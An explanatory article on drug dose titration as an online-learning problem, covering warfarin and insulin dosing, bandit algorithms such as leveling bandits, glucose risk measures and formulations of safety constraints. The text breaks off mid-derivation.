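# Safe dose titration as online learning: adjusting a patient's drug dose without causing harm

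## What is dose titration, and why is it a sequence of decisions?

Dose titration means adjusting a patient's drug dose step by step according to that patient's response. A clinician chooses a starting dose, gives it time to act, and measures something the drug changes, such as blood glucose or how long blood takes to clot. The clinician then keeps, raises or lowers the dose depending on the reading, and measures again.

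Each dose in such a series treats the patient and yields a reading that informs the next dose. Computer scientists study problems like this as online learning, in which a program must improve its choices from data that arrive one at a time, and its choices have consequences even while it is learning. Titration adjusts the dose for one patient, unlike dose escalation in clinical trials, where researchers raise the dose from one group of patients to the next to find a dose for later patients.

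### Why a standard dose fails

A dose-response curve shows how a drug's effect changes with its dose. At low doses the drug does little. As the dose rises, the benefit grows and eventually levels off, while the side effects keep increasing. The doses between too little and too much form the therapeutic window. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies, *E4 Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1996), knowing the curve helps identify a starting dose, a way to adjust it for the particular patient, and a dose above which further increases would probably bring no more benefit.

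A dose-response curve from a trial is usually an average over many people, and one patient's curve can lie well to either side of it. This hardly matters when the therapeutic window is wide, but when it is narrow, the dose that suits the average patient can be useless to one person and dangerous to another.

Warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, is a standard example. Clinicians track its effect with the international normalized ratio (INR), a standardized measure of clotting time, and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3. Too much warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, and too little raises the risk of clots. *The Genetic Polymorphisms of CYP2C9 and VKORC1 in the Saudi Population* describes how the dose a patient needs varies with age, body mass, smoking, sex and variants of the two genes in its title. *Anticoagulation quality with warfarin therapy, and associated factors among adult outpatients*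 covers 402 outpatients in western Ethiopia, whose daily doses ranged from 2.5 to 10 mg, with a mean of 4.5 mg. If those doses were roughly what the patients needed, giving everyone the mean would have given those on the lowest dose nearly twice what they needed and those on the highest less than half. Of the 19 patients who bled, 13 had an INR above the target range, and of the 32 who had clots, 29 had an INR below it.

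Facts about the patient can improve the first guess at the dose, but they do not replace measurement. *A simple formula for predicting the warfarin dose in atrial fibrillation* is meant to improve that guess. It cites a bleeding rate of 10 to 16 percent a year from incorrect dosing and states that clinicians still find the right dose mainly through trial and error.

### Starting low and raising slowly

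Nobody knows at the outset where a patient's curve lies, so doctors usually start with a low dose and raise it slowly. *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration*, the E4 guideline as published by Japan's regulator, PMDA, explains that a lower starting dose protects patients in whom a given dose produces unusually high blood concentrations. It also accepts that physicians, and even regulators, could look at the same data and choose different starting doses, steps and maximum doses, because they weigh risk and benefit differently.

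Insulin dosing for type 2 diabetes turns the habit into an explicit rule. Treatment normally begins with basal insulin, a long-acting form that works around the clock. The American Diabetes Association's chart *Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2* (2024) starts the patient at 10 units a day, or 0.1 to 0.2 units per kilogram of body weight. Its example titration rule adds 2 units every 3 days until fasting glucose reaches its target. If the patient's glucose falls too low (hypoglycemia) and the clinician finds no clear reason, the clinician lowers the dose by 10 to 20 percent. A patient who starts at 10 units and needs 40 gets there after 15 steps, or 45 days. *Type 2 Diabetes* (Marrison, Bragg and Tran, 2026), a review for family physicians, also allows a change as often as every 2 to 3 days.

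Warfarin titration is slower. *Warfarin-Induced Developmental Toxicity* gives half-lives of about 32 and 43 hours for the S- and R-forms that make up the drug, so about 60 to 70 percent of one day's tablet is still in the body when the patient takes the next. In the protocol that *Web-Based Warfarin Management (Alfalfa App) Versus Traditional Warfarin Management* describes, clinicians check the INR weekly at first. They leave the dose alone if the reading is no more than 0.2 outside the target range, and add a quarter of a tablet if it is lower than that. This tolerance helps them avoid changing the dose in response to chance variation. After two readings in a row inside the range, they lengthen the interval between checks by a week, up to a maximum of a month. They return to weekly checks after any dose change.

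Doctors adjust blood-pressure drugs in a similar way. A doctor commonly starts with a low dose, measures the pressure again some weeks later, and raises the dose or adds a second drug if the pressure is still high. Too much medication can leave the patient dizzy or faint. Because the response to the drug depends so much on the patient, Demirel, Ozdemir and Tekin (2021), in *Safe Linear Leveling Bandits*, use blood pressure as a motivating example for algorithms that keep a measurement near a target, a task they call leveling.

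These rules are cautious and easy to follow, but they use very little of the information in a patient's history. The insulin rule takes the same step whether the last increase lowered glucose by a lot or hardly at all. It never estimates the patient's own dose-response curve, whereas a learning algorithm would.

### Insulin before a meal

In type 1 diabetes the pancreas has lost the cells that make insulin, and the patient has to inject a dose, called a bolus, before eating. Many patients work it out with a dose calculator, either on paper or in the software of an insulin pump. The usual formula is:

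dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active

The carbohydrate ratio is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is how much one unit lowers blood glucose, which US clinics measure in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dl). "Insulin on board" is insulin from earlier doses that is still active.

For example, a patient with a carbohydrate ratio of 10 g per unit of insulin and a correction factor of 40 mg/dl per unit is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. Their glucose is 150 mg/dl, their target is 110, and no earlier insulin is still active. The meal needs 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units and the correction needs (150 − 110) ÷ 40 = 1 unit, for a total of 7. If 2 units from an earlier injection were still active, the dose would be 5. The version of the formula in *AIDCare*, a prototype of diabetes software, also keeps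 the dose between zero and a preset maximum.

Different people need different doses for the same meal. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* gives its typical patient a carbohydrate ratio of 15 g per unit and a correction factor of 20, which makes the dose 4 + 2 = 6 units. The pump in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* accepts carbohydrate ratios from 1 to 150 g per unit. Someone has to find the right settings for each patient, and the methods are rough. For instance, the phone app in *Mobile App for Assisting Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* derives both settings from the patient's total daily insulin. If the patient's glucose is poorly controlled, an endocrinologist first adjusts that total after reading a three-day logbook of glucose measurements.

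*Comparison of Insulin Pump Bolus Calculators Reveals Wide Variation in Dose Recommendations* (Buchanan, Zabinsky and Ferrara-Cook, 2021) found large differences between the doses that the calculators in insulin pumps recommend. *ESCADA* (Demirel, Celik and Tekin, 2021), a paper on a learning algorithm for mealtime insulin, cites research in which correction doses made up 9 percent of patients' daily insulin, and attributes this to the calculators' failures. Such a calculator does not learn, so if it recommends 7 units today, it will recommend 7 units for the same inputs tomorrow, whatever happened after today's meal.

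### Why low glucose is the more urgent danger

Suppose the patient's true carbohydrate ratio is 15 g per unit, but the calculator still uses 10. The meal required 4 units and the calculator allowed 6, so the 7-unit dose is 2 units too large. At 40 mg/dl per unit, the excess lowers glucose to 30, which is 80 mg/dl below the target. Now suppose the true ratio is 7.5. The meal required 8 units, so the dose is 2 units too small and glucose ends at 190, which is 80 mg/dl above the target. The calculator's arithmetic simplifies the body's response, which includes some defenses against falling glucose, but it shows how much the effect of a 2-unit error depends on its direction.

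A patient at 190 mg/dl has hyperglycemia (in this setting, glucose above 180) and would probably correct it at the next meal. A reading of 30 is an emergency. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) sets the threshold for hypoglycemia at 70 mg/dl. Below 54, the brain begins to run short of glucose and the patient needs immediate treatment. Severe hypoglycemia, in which the patient needs another person's help to recover, can progress to seizure, coma or death.

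High glucose does most of its damage over years, to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, intensive treatment of type 1 diabetes cut the development and progression of such complications by 50 to 76 percent. High glucose can also cause acute crises that can kill without prompt treatment, as *Re-starting or initiating guideline-recommended hypoglycemic agents for patients admitted with hyperglycemic crisis* describes. For the dose before a single meal, though, low glucose is normally the greater danger, and the American Diabetes Association sets stricter goals for low glucose than for high glucose in patients who wear a continuous glucose sensor. Most adults should spend less than 4 percent of the time below 70 mg/dl, just under an hour a day, but may spend up to a quarter of it above 180.

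Aggressive glucose lowering has also gone wrong on a larger scale. ACCORD, a trial of near-normal glucose targets in type 2 diabetes, stopped early, after a median of 3.5 years, because more patients died under intensive treatment. The association's concerns about the treatment plan include rapid escalation, large early doses of insulin and frequent hypoglycemia, though the link between hypoglycemia and the deaths was not straightforward.

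### The vocabulary of learning

In machine learning terms, the insulin dose is the *action*. The *context* is the information available before each dose, here the carbohydrate in the meal and the current glucose. The *outcome* is a later glucose reading. In their experiments with ESCADA, Demirel and colleagues use the reading 150 minutes after the meal. They write the outcome as y = f(z, d) + noise, where z is the context, d is the dose, and f is the patient's unknown response curve.

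After giving 7 units, the learner sees what that dose did, but not what 6 or 8 units would have done at the same meal. This is called *bandit feedback*, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one lever learns nothing directly about the others. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses repeatedly and gets this kind of feedback after each choice.

Suppose 7 units of insulin before a certain breakfast has repeatedly brought the patient's blood glucose to about 135 mg/dl, which is safe but above the target of 110. Giving 7 units again is *exploitation*, because it uses what the learner already knows. The learner could instead try 8 units, which is *exploration*. The larger dose may bring the patient's glucose to 95, which is closer to the target, or it may bring it below 70.

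*Regret* is the total amount by which the chosen doses fall short of the best ones. Here it is the distance between expected glucose and the target, added up over all meals. If the target is 110 mg/dl and three doses have expected results of 140, 95 and 118 mg/dl, the regret is 30 + 15 + 8 = 53 mg/dl. Researchers can compute it exactly only in simulation, where they know f.

Choosing a dose sensibly requires a measure of how reliable the learner's estimates are. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. A *Gaussian process* gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point of an unknown curve, assuming that similar doses in similar contexts have similar effects.

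A single reading improves the model's estimates mainly at doses close to the one the patient took. Suppose the model starts with an estimate of 120 mg/dl at every dose, with a standard deviation of 40, and single readings scatter around the expected response with a standard deviation of 20. (A flat starting estimate is crude, since more insulin should mean less glucose, but it simplifies the arithmetic.) The patient takes 7 units and the reading is 90, which is 30 below the estimate. The model moves its estimate by a fraction 40² ÷ (40² + 20²) = 0.8 of that gap, to 96, and the standard deviation at 7 units drops to 18. At 7.5 units, if the model assumes a correlation of 0.9 with the response at 7, the estimate moves to 98 and the standard deviation to 24. At 12 units, with an assumed correlation of 0.2, the estimate moves only to 115 and the standard deviation to 39. An interval of two standard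 deviations either way runs from 60 to 132 at 7 units and from about 36 to 194 at 12.

In a bandit problem, the dose at each meal affects only the next reading. A *Markov decision process* also allows a dose to affect later meals. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward or penalty at each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. For insulin, the state might include current glucose, food not yet absorbed and insulin still active. A large dose at lunch changes the patient's state at dinner. Reinforcement learning, the general study of learning by trial and feedback, covers both models. The bandit is much easier to analyze, but it leaves out carryover, the part of an earlier dose's effect that is still present at the next dose.

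### Who bears the cost of a trial

An algorithm that tests a poor insulin dose can make a patient ill, while a shop that tests a poor website layout only loses some sales. The algorithm has to try doses whose effects are uncertain, because a dose whose effect is fully known provides no new information, and the patient is harmed when one of them turns out badly. Demirel and colleagues call online experimentation in the clinic hazardous and tested ESCADA on simulated patients. In the paper on leveling bandits, Demirel and colleagues describe safety and performance as competing objectives, because cautious dosing also limits how much the algorithm can explore.

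Refusing to try a new dose does not protect the patient either. In the Ethiopian warfarin cohort, clinicians left the dose unchanged on 558 occasions when the INR was below the range, and nearly all the clots occurred when the INR was below the range. The patient who stays at 7 units because 8 is untested runs no new risk of a low reading, but their reading after breakfast stays at 135.

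## How is holding a measurement near a target written as a learning problem?

A doctor might want a patient's glucose to land close to a target after every meal and never leave a safe range. Leveling expresses these two wishes separately, as a score for each dose and a limit on which doses are allowed. In the ESCADA paper, Demirel and colleagues ask the learner to choose doses d₁ to d_N that

minimize |f(z₁, d₁) − T| + … + |f(z_N, d_N) − T|

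subject to T_min ≤ f(z_n, d_n) ≤ T_max in every round n.

For mealtime insulin, a round is one meal. As before, z is the context, d is the dose and f is the expected glucose after the meal. The learner sees only y, a noisy reading of f. In the paper's experiments, meals contain 20 to 80 g of carbohydrate, and glucose before the meal is 100 to 150 mg/dl. The limits T_min and T_max are 70 and 180 mg/dl, and the target T is 112.5 mg/dl.

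The sum is the regret. Regret normally compares each choice with the best one available. Demirel and colleagues assume that in every context some dose brings f exactly to T, so the best possible distance is zero and each choice adds its full distance from T to the regret. This assumption can fail when, for example, a patient at 90 mg/dl eats almost nothing, because insulin only lowers glucose and no dose can raise it to 112.5.

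The safety condition is a stagewise constraint, so every dose must satisfy it, and a week of good results cannot make up for one dose with an expected glucose of 60. The constraint applies only to the expected glucose f, so chance variation can still push a reading y outside the range.

The clinician can set the target and the limits for each patient, and the algorithm takes them as inputs rather than searching for better ones. In one simulation, Demirel and colleagues set the target at 140 mg/dl for adults, 110 for adolescents and 125 for children.

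### The linear version

In *Safe Linear Leveling Bandits*, Demirel and colleagues assume that the response is a weighted sum. They join the context and the dose into one list of numbers, x, and write the outcome as xᵀθ* plus noise. The term xᵀθ* is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight in θ*, and the learner does not know the weights. If K is the target and C₁ and C₂ are the lower and upper limits, the regret is the sum of |xᵀθ* − K| over all rounds, and every round must satisfy C₁ ≤ xᵀθ* ≤ C₂.

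The dose calculator's arithmetic has this form. For the patient with a carbohydrate ratio of 10 g per unit and a correction factor of 40 mg/dl per unit, each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 4 mg/dl and each unit of insulin lowers it by 40, so θ* = (4, 1, −40). A meal of 60 g, a starting glucose of 150 and a dose of 7 units give x = (60, 150, 7). The expected glucose is 240 + 150 − 280 = 110 mg/dl.

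The learner then has three numbers to estimate instead of a whole curve, and it learns something about every dose from each meal. But the model assumes that the eighth unit of insulin lowers glucose exactly as much as the first. The linear version also requires that a dose reaching the target exist, even when the weights are slightly off. Where no such dose exists, the paper suggests measuring regret against the best dose available.

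### The best outcome is in the middle

In an ordinary bandit problem, the outcome is a reward, and more is better. Suppose the same patient, before the same meal, could take 5, 7 or 8.25 units, with expected glucose of 190, 110 and 60 mg/dl. An algorithm that maximizes expected glucose, f, would give 5 units, leaving glucose above the safe range and 77.5 mg/dl above the target, the farthest of the three. Minimizing f would give 8.25 units and lead to hypoglycemia.

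The standard way of exploring fails for the same reason. Many bandit algorithms follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means they choose the action whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. In the earlier Gaussian process example, the interval ran from 60 to 132 mg/dl at 7 units and from about 36 to 194 mg/dl at 12 units. An upper-confidence rule would choose 12 units for the patient because 194 is higher than 132.

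In leveling, optimism about a dose means assuming its true response is as close to the target as the interval allows. Both of those intervals contain 112.5, so either dose could hit the target exactly. The algorithm needs another rule to choose between them, and ESCADA supplies one. In the linear version, a choice is optimistic when the learner's sampled weights predict a response exactly at the target.

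The measurement can also be dangerous when it is either too high or too low, whereas safe bandit algorithms more often face a single limit. *Safety by Design* (2026), for example, studies a learner that maximizes a reward while keeping a cost below a known threshold. A very small dose is usually safe when the only danger is too much of something, but this is not true of insulin. By the calculator's arithmetic, a patient who takes none would have a blood glucose of 390 mg/dl after the meal. Blood sodium is similar, since patients come to harm both below 135 and above 145 milliequivalents per liter.

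### Turning distance into a reward

An obvious fix is to define a reward that is highest at the target, such as −|y − T|, and give it to an ordinary bandit algorithm. Demirel and colleagues call this a pseudo-reward and object that many such rewards look reasonable, yet an algorithm behaves differently with each. They tested three, and the table shows how much each falls when a reading moves 10 mg/dl further from the target.

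| Pseudo-reward | Fall from 0 to 10 mg/dl off target | Fall from 50 to 60 mg/dl off target |
|---|---|---|
| −log(\|y − T\| + 1) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 − exp(\|y − T\| / 20) | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| −\|y − T\| | 10 | 10 |

Without noise, all three rewards rank any set of doses in the same order, but they differ in how easy they are to learn. Glucose may well change smoothly with the dose, as a Gaussian process assumes, but the logarithmic reward has a narrow spike at the target and is nearly flat elsewhere. A learner that has not yet hit the spike therefore gets little indication of where it is. The exponential reward is fairly flat near the target and drops steeply further out.

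GP-UCB, a standard upper-confidence algorithm that uses a Gaussian process, was tested with each reward on 30 simulated patients. Glucose ended outside the range of 70 to 180 after 44 percent of doses with the logarithmic reward, 37 percent with the exponential one and 9 percent with −|y − T|. For two algorithms that modeled glucose directly, also without a safety mechanism, the rates were 0.7 and 1.4 percent. These two choose doses by quite different rules, which suggests that much of their advantage came from modeling glucose instead of the reward.

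Published rewards for glucose control differ even more. Suppose a patient's glucose dips to 75 mg/dl after a meal and never passes 180. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* gives this result its highest score, +50. In *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, a reading of 75 earns the lowest score, −10, because the safe range starts at 80. A reading of 40 also earns −10, so that reward does not distinguish a slightly low reading from an emergency. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* gives its top score only to readings of 140 to 180 mg/dl, though its patients are recovering from heart surgery.

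### A distance has no direction

A reward based on distance also discards information. Suppose 6 units bring glucose to 140 mg/dl and 8 units bring it to 85. If the response is continuous, some dose between 6 and 8 hits the target of 112.5. A learner that records only the distances has 27.5 for both doses, which doesn't show whether the better dose lies between them or beyond them. Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions*, make this point in general for measurements without noise, and recommend modeling the measured quantity and calculating the score from it.

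Ye, Goli and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design*, studied when modeling the measurement helps. They proved that seeing the measurement adds nothing if each score corresponds to exactly one measurement and the learner that sees it starts from the same assumptions as the one that sees only the score. The score (h − 3)², where h is the measurement, doesn't meet the first condition, because measurements on either side of 3 can score the same. In their tests with this score, modeling the measurement cut the final regret (here the gap between the best point found and the true best) by 99.6 percent on average. The gain was small and not statistically significant when the learner had to trade this score off against a second objective. None of these tests involved patients or a safety limit.

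For insulin, this means that recording only the distance from the target loses nothing as long as every reading is above it, because the learner then knows which way to change the dose. As the learner nears the right dose, some readings will fall above the target and some below, and the learner can no longer tell from the distance alone whether to raise or lower the dose.

Judging whether a dose is safe also requires knowing whether glucose is above or below the target. The lower limit of 70 mg/dl is 42.5 from the target and the upper limit of 180 is 67.5 away, so a distance of 50 could mean a safe 162.5 or a hypoglycemic 62.5. A reward-based learner would need a second Gaussian process for glucose itself to tell these apart, and Demirel and colleagues note that this doubles the computation. One model would be enough if the target were exactly halfway between the limits.

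### What noise does to the distance

Suppose a dose has an expected glucose exactly at the target of 112.5 mg/dl, and readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dl. Readings above and below the target both count as positive distances, so they don't cancel out. The average distance is 15 × √(2/π), or about 12 mg/dl, so even a perfect dose has an average pseudo-reward of about −12.

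Noise also makes nearly right doses hard to tell apart. If a dose's expected glucose is 5 mg/dl off target, the average distance from target is about 12.6 mg/dl, and the average reward differs by only 0.6 from that of a dose whose expected glucose is on target. The learner would need many meals to detect that difference. A learner that models glucose can instead use the readings, which still differ by 5 mg/dl on average.

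A standard Gaussian process assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which allows negative values, but a distance can never be negative. *Bayesian Target-Vector Optimization for Efficient Parameter Reconstruction* (2022) therefore calls the predictions of a Gaussian process fitted to squared distances necessarily incorrect. *Robust Bayesian Target Value Optimization* (2023) instead models the output with a Gaussian process and derives the squared error from that model.

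Leveling regret avoids the problem by using f instead of y, so a dose with an expected glucose of 112.5 has zero regret however much the readings scatter. Its drawback is that it ignores differences in scatter between doses.

### An earlier example from electricity

In *Target Tracking for Contextual Bandits*, Brégère, Gaillard and colleagues (2019) had already studied a learner that tries to hit a target, in their case an electricity provider that wants average consumption to match a level that changes over time. In each round, the provider sees the context, such as temperature and time of day, and decides what share of customers to offer a low, normal or high price. It then observes average consumption, and its loss is the squared difference between that consumption and the target.

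The algorithm estimates how consumption responds to prices, calculates the expected loss of each option, and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It then chooses the option with the lowest result. As in leveling, the algorithm is optimistic about how close each option will come to the target. Regret after N rounds grows roughly as N^(2/3) at most, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. If the noise is the same for every price and the target is always reachable, the bound improves to about (log N)². The method was tested in a simulation fitted to data from 980 London customers.

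Their loss does account for scatter, because the expected squared distance from the target equals the squared distance of the average from the target plus the variance of the noise. Suppose one insulin dose puts glucose on target on average, with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dl, and another puts it 10 mg/dl off target on average, with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dl. The expected squared distances are 900 and 100 + 225 = 325, so the second dose is better by this loss. The first would be better by leveling regret.

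The electricity problem has no safe range, and a poor choice of prices only makes consumption miss its target. Demirel and colleagues cite this problem as closely related work and add a safe range with a lower and an upper limit.

### When a reward is the natural choice

Some treatments have no target between too low and too high. If a cancer drug shrinks a tumor, more shrinkage is better. The tumor's response can then serve directly as the reward, and the natural problem is to maximize it while keeping toxicity below a limit. Much of the research on adaptive clinical trials takes this form. The objection to pseudo-rewards applies when a reward has to be invented because the measurement is not something to maximize.

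### Low and high readings are not equally harmful

The distance |f − T| treats 75 and 150 mg/dl as equally bad, since both are 37.5 from the target. Diabetes researchers have long used measures that count low glucose more heavily. One is a risk function, given in *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing*, that assigns a risk to each glucose reading G:

r(G) = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

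The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end. The risk is zero at 112.5 mg/dl, which is why that value is the target in the ESCADA experiments. The risk is almost the same at 70 as at 180.

| Glucose (mg/dl) | Distance from 112.5 | Risk r(G) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52.5 | 13.6 |
| 75 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| 110 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 150 | 37.5 | 2.9 |
| 190 | 77.5 | 9.6 |

The dose that leads to 60 has the highest risk of the three in the earlier example, even though the dose that leads to 190 is farthest from the target.

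The *low blood glucose index* (LBGI) is the average of r over all readings, with every reading above 112.5 counted as zero. The *high blood glucose index* (HBGI) is the same average, but with every reading below 112.5 counted as zero. For readings of 60, 110 and 190, the LBGI is about 4.5 and the HBGI about 3.2. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, an LBGI of up to 1.1 means minimal risk of hypoglycemia and one above 5 means high risk. *Diabetes Technology* reports that the LBGI typically explained 40 to 55 percent of the variance in significant hypoglycemia over the following three to six months.

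A learner could minimize r instead of the distance. If only f mattered, the best dose would stay the same, because both measures are zero at 112.5, and only the penalty for missing the target would change. But scatter in the readings changes the best dose too. With a standard deviation of 15 mg/dl, the average risk is lowest when the expected glucose is about 115, slightly above the target, because low readings are riskier than high ones equally far from the target. The learner should aim higher when a patient's readings scatter more.

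Choosing a risk function is difficult for the same reason as choosing a reward, because there are several options. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes a second one, the Magni risk function, which is zero at about 139 mg/dl. Switching from one function to the other would move the target by more than 25 mg/dl.

Demirel and colleagues keep the plain distance from the target in the objective and report the LBGI and HBGI as separate results. Their extra protection against low glucose comes from the safe range, whose lower limit is closer to the target than its upper limit.

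## What can "safe" mean, and which meaning protects the patient?

A safe range of 70 to 180 mg/dl defines which glucose values are acceptable. A learning algorithm also needs a rule for how often a patient's glucose may leave the range, how far outside it may go, and whether good control after some meals can make up for poor control after others. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common versions of this rule in reinforcement learning alone.

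### A budget for total harm

One of the most popular versions is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost to each step of an ordinary Markov decision process and limits the expected total:

maximize E[r₁ + … + r_N] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_N] ≤ B

Here r is the reward at each meal, c is the cost, B is the budget, and E is the average over all the ways treatment could turn out. For insulin, the cost might be 1 if glucose falls below 70 mg/dl after a meal and 0 otherwise, with a budget of 1 per 100 meals.

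Part of the appeal is that the cost has the same form as the reward, so a designer can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and train an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result.

If the limit is an average of one low reading per 100 meals, a patient whose glucose is 110 after 99 meals and 35 after the hundredth meets it exactly. The average can also be taken across patients. If 99 patients have no low readings in 100 meals and one patient has a low reading after every meal, the average is still one per patient. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, object to population averages because a safety margin in one case can offset an unsafe decision in another.

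Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated people with diabetes. Dosing policies that stayed within their penalty limits in training often broke safety requirements on new patients. The penalties also covered intervening too often, so a policy could in principle offset riskier glucose levels by intervening less. Adding a check on the predicted effect of each proposed action raised time in range by 13 to 14 percent for strong algorithms.

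### Staying close to the usual treatment

Conservative bandits limit how much the learner may lose compared with an existing treatment. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new web pages but can never afford to be more than 10 percent behind its usual revenue. The learner has a default action with expected reward μ₀, and after every round t it must satisfy

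μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

where μ(a) is the expected reward of action a, and α is the tolerated loss.

For insulin, the default could be the dose calculator, and the reward could be the share of the next few hours that the patient spends in the safe range. Suppose the calculator averages 0.8 per meal and α is 0.1, so the learner must average at least 90% of that, or 0.72. Each calculator dose then adds 0.08 to a reserve. After nine meals, or three days, the reserve is 0.72, and the learner may give a dose predicted to keep the patient out of range the whole time. Three days of good glucose don't make up for hypoglycemia today in the way that a company's past revenue can make up for a loss.

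*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) closes this gap by requiring the expected reward in every round to be at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's. The patient's safety then depends on how good the baseline is. In the earlier example of a calculator with the wrong carbohydrate ratio, the usual dose brought glucose down to 30, so requiring a new dose to do nearly as well would not protect the patient.

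### A limit on every dose

A stagewise constraint, such as the one in leveling, applies at every meal, so a safer dose at one meal can't make up for a riskier dose at another. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives each action a reward and a cost, and requires the expected cost to stay at or below a threshold τ in every round, regardless of earlier rounds.

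Pacchiano and colleagues also study a looser version, because they consider the strict one too restrictive for many applications. The learner assigns a probability to each action and picks one at random, and only the average weighted by those probabilities has to meet the limit. By the calculator's arithmetic, 7 units bring our patient to 110 mg/dl and 9 units to 30. A learner that gives 7 units with probability 0.9 and 9 units with probability 0.1 has an average expected glucose of 102, well above a lower limit of 70, but it causes an emergency at one meal in ten.

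The choice of cost matters as much as the form of the limit. Hu and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial in which the cost is 1 if the patient has an adverse event and 0 if not. The expected cost is then the probability of harm, so limiting it limits how often patients are hurt. Cancer trials do the same when they cap the rate of serious toxicity. But yes-or-no outcomes give a learner little information. Glucose readings of 72 and 120 would both count as 0, and the learner might see hypoglycemia after only about 1 meal in 100.

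### Expected glucose and actual glucose

Suppose a dose gives an expected glucose of 75 mg/dl, which meets a lower limit of 70. Suppose also that the patient's true glucose varies from meal to meal, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The limit is only a third of a standard deviation below the average, so glucose falls below 70 after about 37 percent of meals and below 54 after about 8 percent. A patient who takes this dose three times a day becomes hypoglycemic about once a day, even though the expected glucose is above the limit.

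A limit on the realized outcome applies to the glucose G that the patient actually reaches:

P(G < 70) ≤ δ at every dose

To limit the risk of glucose falling below 70 mg/dl to 1 percent, expected glucose has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations above that limit, which is 70 + 2.33 × 15, or about 105 mg/dl. A matching 1 percent limit on the risk of exceeding 180 requires an expected glucose of at most 145. Expected glucose therefore has to stay between 105 and 145, rather than anywhere from 70 to 180. If the standard deviation is above about 24 mg/dl, no dose meets both limits. The clinician must then accept more risk, widen the range, or help the patient reduce the variation, perhaps with more regular meals.

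Some of the conditions that Wachi and colleagues list are stricter and require safety with probability 1. No dose can meet this requirement if results follow a bell curve, because even a dose of zero has some chance of a very low result.

The 1 percent limit still permits harm. At three meals a day, a patient could have 11 episodes of hypoglycemia a year even if every dose met the limit.

### Measurement error is not hypoglycemia

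The standard deviation in these calculations describes true glucose, but readings also vary because meters and sensors are imprecise. Suppose readings scatter around 75 mg/dl with a standard deviation of 15, so that 37 percent of them are below 70. Those low readings reflect real hypoglycemia if all of the scatter is biological variation. If all of it is measurement error, true glucose is 75 after every meal and the patient is never hypoglycemic.

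Usually the scatter is a mixture of real variation and measurement error. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so real variation of 12 and measurement error of 9 give a total of √(144 + 81) = 15. True glucose then falls below 70 after about 34 percent of meals, and limiting that risk to 1 percent requires an expected glucose of 98 instead of 105. Treating all the scatter as real is therefore cautious, and keeps this patient's expected glucose 7 mg/dl higher than the 1 percent limit requires.

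ESCADA limits the expected response f. If the noise in the readings were purely measurement error, f would be the patient's true glucose, and the limit would protect the patient fully. The limit does not cover any biological variation in the noise. One reading per meal cannot separate biological variation from measurement error, but two readings taken at the same moment can help, because they differ only through measurement error. Measurement error does harm only when someone acts on it, for instance by treating a falsely high reading.

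### A bandit that limits the realized cost

In *Safety by Design*, published in August 2026, Spyros Dragazis and Aldo Pacchiano build a limit on realized outcomes into a learning algorithm. Their model is

benefit: R = g(a) × (r(x) + noise)

cost: C = g(a) × (c(x) + noise)

The dose a runs from 0 to 1, and x is the patient's context. The known curve g rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at the full dose, and might come from earlier studies of the drug. The expected benefit and toxicity at the full dose are r(x) and c(x). In the main version, each is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, with unknown weights.

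Because g multiplies the noise too, larger doses have less predictable effects. Insulin could plausibly behave this way. If the effect of each unit varied between meals with a standard deviation of 2 mg/dl, the standard deviation would be 6 mg/dl for a 3-unit dose and 20 mg/dl for a 10-unit dose. Keeping the risk of hypoglycemia at 1 percent would then require an expected glucose of 84 mg/dl after the small dose and 117 mg/dl after the large one. A single safety margin for all meals would be too wide for snacks or too narrow for dinners.

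The algorithm must satisfy P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ in every round. It does not know the exact distribution of the noise, only that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation κ. Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that the condition holds whenever

g(a) × (c(x) + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

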